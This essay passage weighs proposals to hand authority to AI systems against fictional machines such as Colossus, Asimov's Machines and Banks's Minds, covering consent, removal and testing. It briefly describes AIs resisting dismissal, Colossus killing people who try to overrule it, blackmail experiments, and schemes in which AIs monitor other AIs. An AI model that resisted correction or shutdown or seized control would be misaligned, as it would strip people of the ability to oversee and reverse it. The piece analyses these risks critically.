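The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an alternative in which people use well-behaved AIs to monitor the others, and keep the monitors ahead in capability so that no misbehaving AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks humanity will fail at this on its current path. The plan would require a limit on the speed of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. People would also depend on the monitors, which would have to be both very capable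 and trustworthy.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the more modest proposal that companies report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. That wouldn't stop a handover, but officials would find out while one was under way, unlike the public in "The Evitable Conflict", who never find out.

### Gods, Labradors and Skynet

Parekh makes the clearest reference to one of the famous fictional machines. He explains that handoverism does not mean a Skynet takeover, because people would give up control "gently, and by choice". The comparison works well to distinguish handoverism from an AI killing everyone.

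Skynet works less well as a contrast to a voluntary handover, because officials in the *Terminator* films choose to give it control of the weapons, as officials do with the computer in *Colossus*. A reader who knows only that a handover isn't like Skynet may conclude that it is safe if people choose it freely, but in both stories people make that choice freely and then can't reverse it.

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian whom Castro quotes, also sets aside killer robots. His greatest fear is that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, because the systems that control the world will have become too complicated. He names no story, but Asimov's Susan Calvin says much the same about the Machines.

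The Culture did not come up, although people on several sides cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay in which Amodei uses *The Player of Games* to argue that good values win. Mills took from it the passage about distributing resources. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, took from it a picture of people living off the work of "loving, paternalistic intelligences". A critic could have pointed out that the essay holds up a society run by machines as an example, but this would have been weak evidence that Amodei wants to live under them, since he doesn't mention the machines there.

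Most of the dispute's images come from religion. Alexander calls his fifth form "God", the Anthropic slide shows a god in a box, and Zhou's title seems to blend "God" with "Claude". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, also drew on religion when he argued against handing authority to AI. He cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth, and added, "not to robots, not to agents."

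"God" is a convenient word for supporters because its definition includes goodness and wisdom, which they would have to show that a machine has. Opponents can use the word to suggest idolatry, which may move an audience without informing it about the machine. Neither side can check the image against a text, as a reader can check a claim about Colossus. Stories also tend to include someone who objects, such as Stephen Byerley in Asimov or Forbin in *Colossus*, but the image of an AI as God includes no such character.

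Musk's comparison is more candid. According to Mills, he has said for over a decade that people living with superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors", though he also supports brain implants to help them keep up. A Labrador may be warm, well fed and loved, but it can't choose or dismiss its owner, or decide whether it is neutered.

### Consent, removal and proof

Alexander's "God" is the form closest to the machines of fiction, and the table below sets it beside three of them.

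| Ruler | Who gives it power | What it decides | Can people overrule it? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's "God" | People who have satisfied themselves that it is aligned | Its own direction and humanity's | The proposed prompt reserves no veto | The prompt makes no provision for it |
| Asimov's Machines | Officials and managers who follow their advice | The world economy and, secretly, which opponents lose their posts | In form, since they only advise, but they plan around people who ignore them | Hardly, since they run the whole world's economy |
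| Colossus | The American president | First the use of nuclear weapons, then anything it likes | No, and it kills people who try | No, since it claims the whole world |
| The Minds | The novels begin long after the Minds took charge, and other AIs design new ones | How ships and habitats run, and secret operations abroad | By vote, but voters rely on Minds for information and can't vote on secrets | Yes, but they lose the Culture's technology |

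Citing the Culture in answer to Teslo's question about consent leaves out the hardest decision, whether to trust the first Mind, because nobody in Banks's main stories has to make it. In *Colossus*, the president makes such a decision for his own country, and people in Siberia die as a result. A company's staff would likewise be deciding for eight billion people if they satisfied themselves that their AI was good and told it to arrange the world. Jack Despain Zhou, a writer with no background in AI, publicly answered "I do not consent" in November.

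A worldwide referendum would be much fairer than a decision by a company, but it wouldn't settle the matter. If 60 percent voted yes, the others would live under the machine too, and so would everyone born later. Ordinary elections have the same defect, but people tolerate it because they get to vote again. Zhou thinks that every society, and even every mind, is a coalition of competing wills, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to reject it. He concludes that no single force can deserve authority over everybody. That goes too far for elected governments, which can be voted out, but his argument is much harder to answer when the transfer of power is permanent.

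Being able to remove the machine also limits the harm a mistake can do. Suppose people are 95 percent sure that a machine is good. If they can dismiss it after four years, they accept a 5 percent chance of four bad years, but if they can't, the bad rule could continue for as long as the machine lasts.

A parliament could easily write a right of dismissal into law, but it could hardly use that right against a machine that ran the power grid and wrote the reports it relied on. Even a kind machine might resist dismissal. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because they believe that humanity needs them, and they may be correct. Anthropic, by contrast, aims to train Claude to accept correction, but an AI that lets people overrule it doesn't have the kind of authority that Alexander's prompt would give.

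People in the Culture can at least leave, but only because they have somewhere else to go. If a single AI were instructed to arrange the world, people would have nowhere else to go unless the AI chose to leave them such a place.

Banks could make the Minds good by writing them that way, but a laboratory would have to rely on tests. If it picked 3,000 situations at random from those the machine would face, and the machine behaved well in all of them, the laboratory could be about 95 percent confident that the machine misbehaves in fewer than 1 situation in 1,000. A machine that misbehaved more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the machine makes a million decisions a day, the same result is consistent with almost 1,000 bad decisions a day.

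Even that figure is valid only if the tests resemble the job. Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed that good behavior in one test may not carry over to other situations, and no test can reproduce holding power that nobody can take back. In the film, Colossus makes its first unprogrammed demand after it gains control of the missiles. Once a machine governs, people could in principle judge it by results, as they judge governments now. But they would need to learn the results from someone other than the machine, which even the Culture's voters can seldom do.
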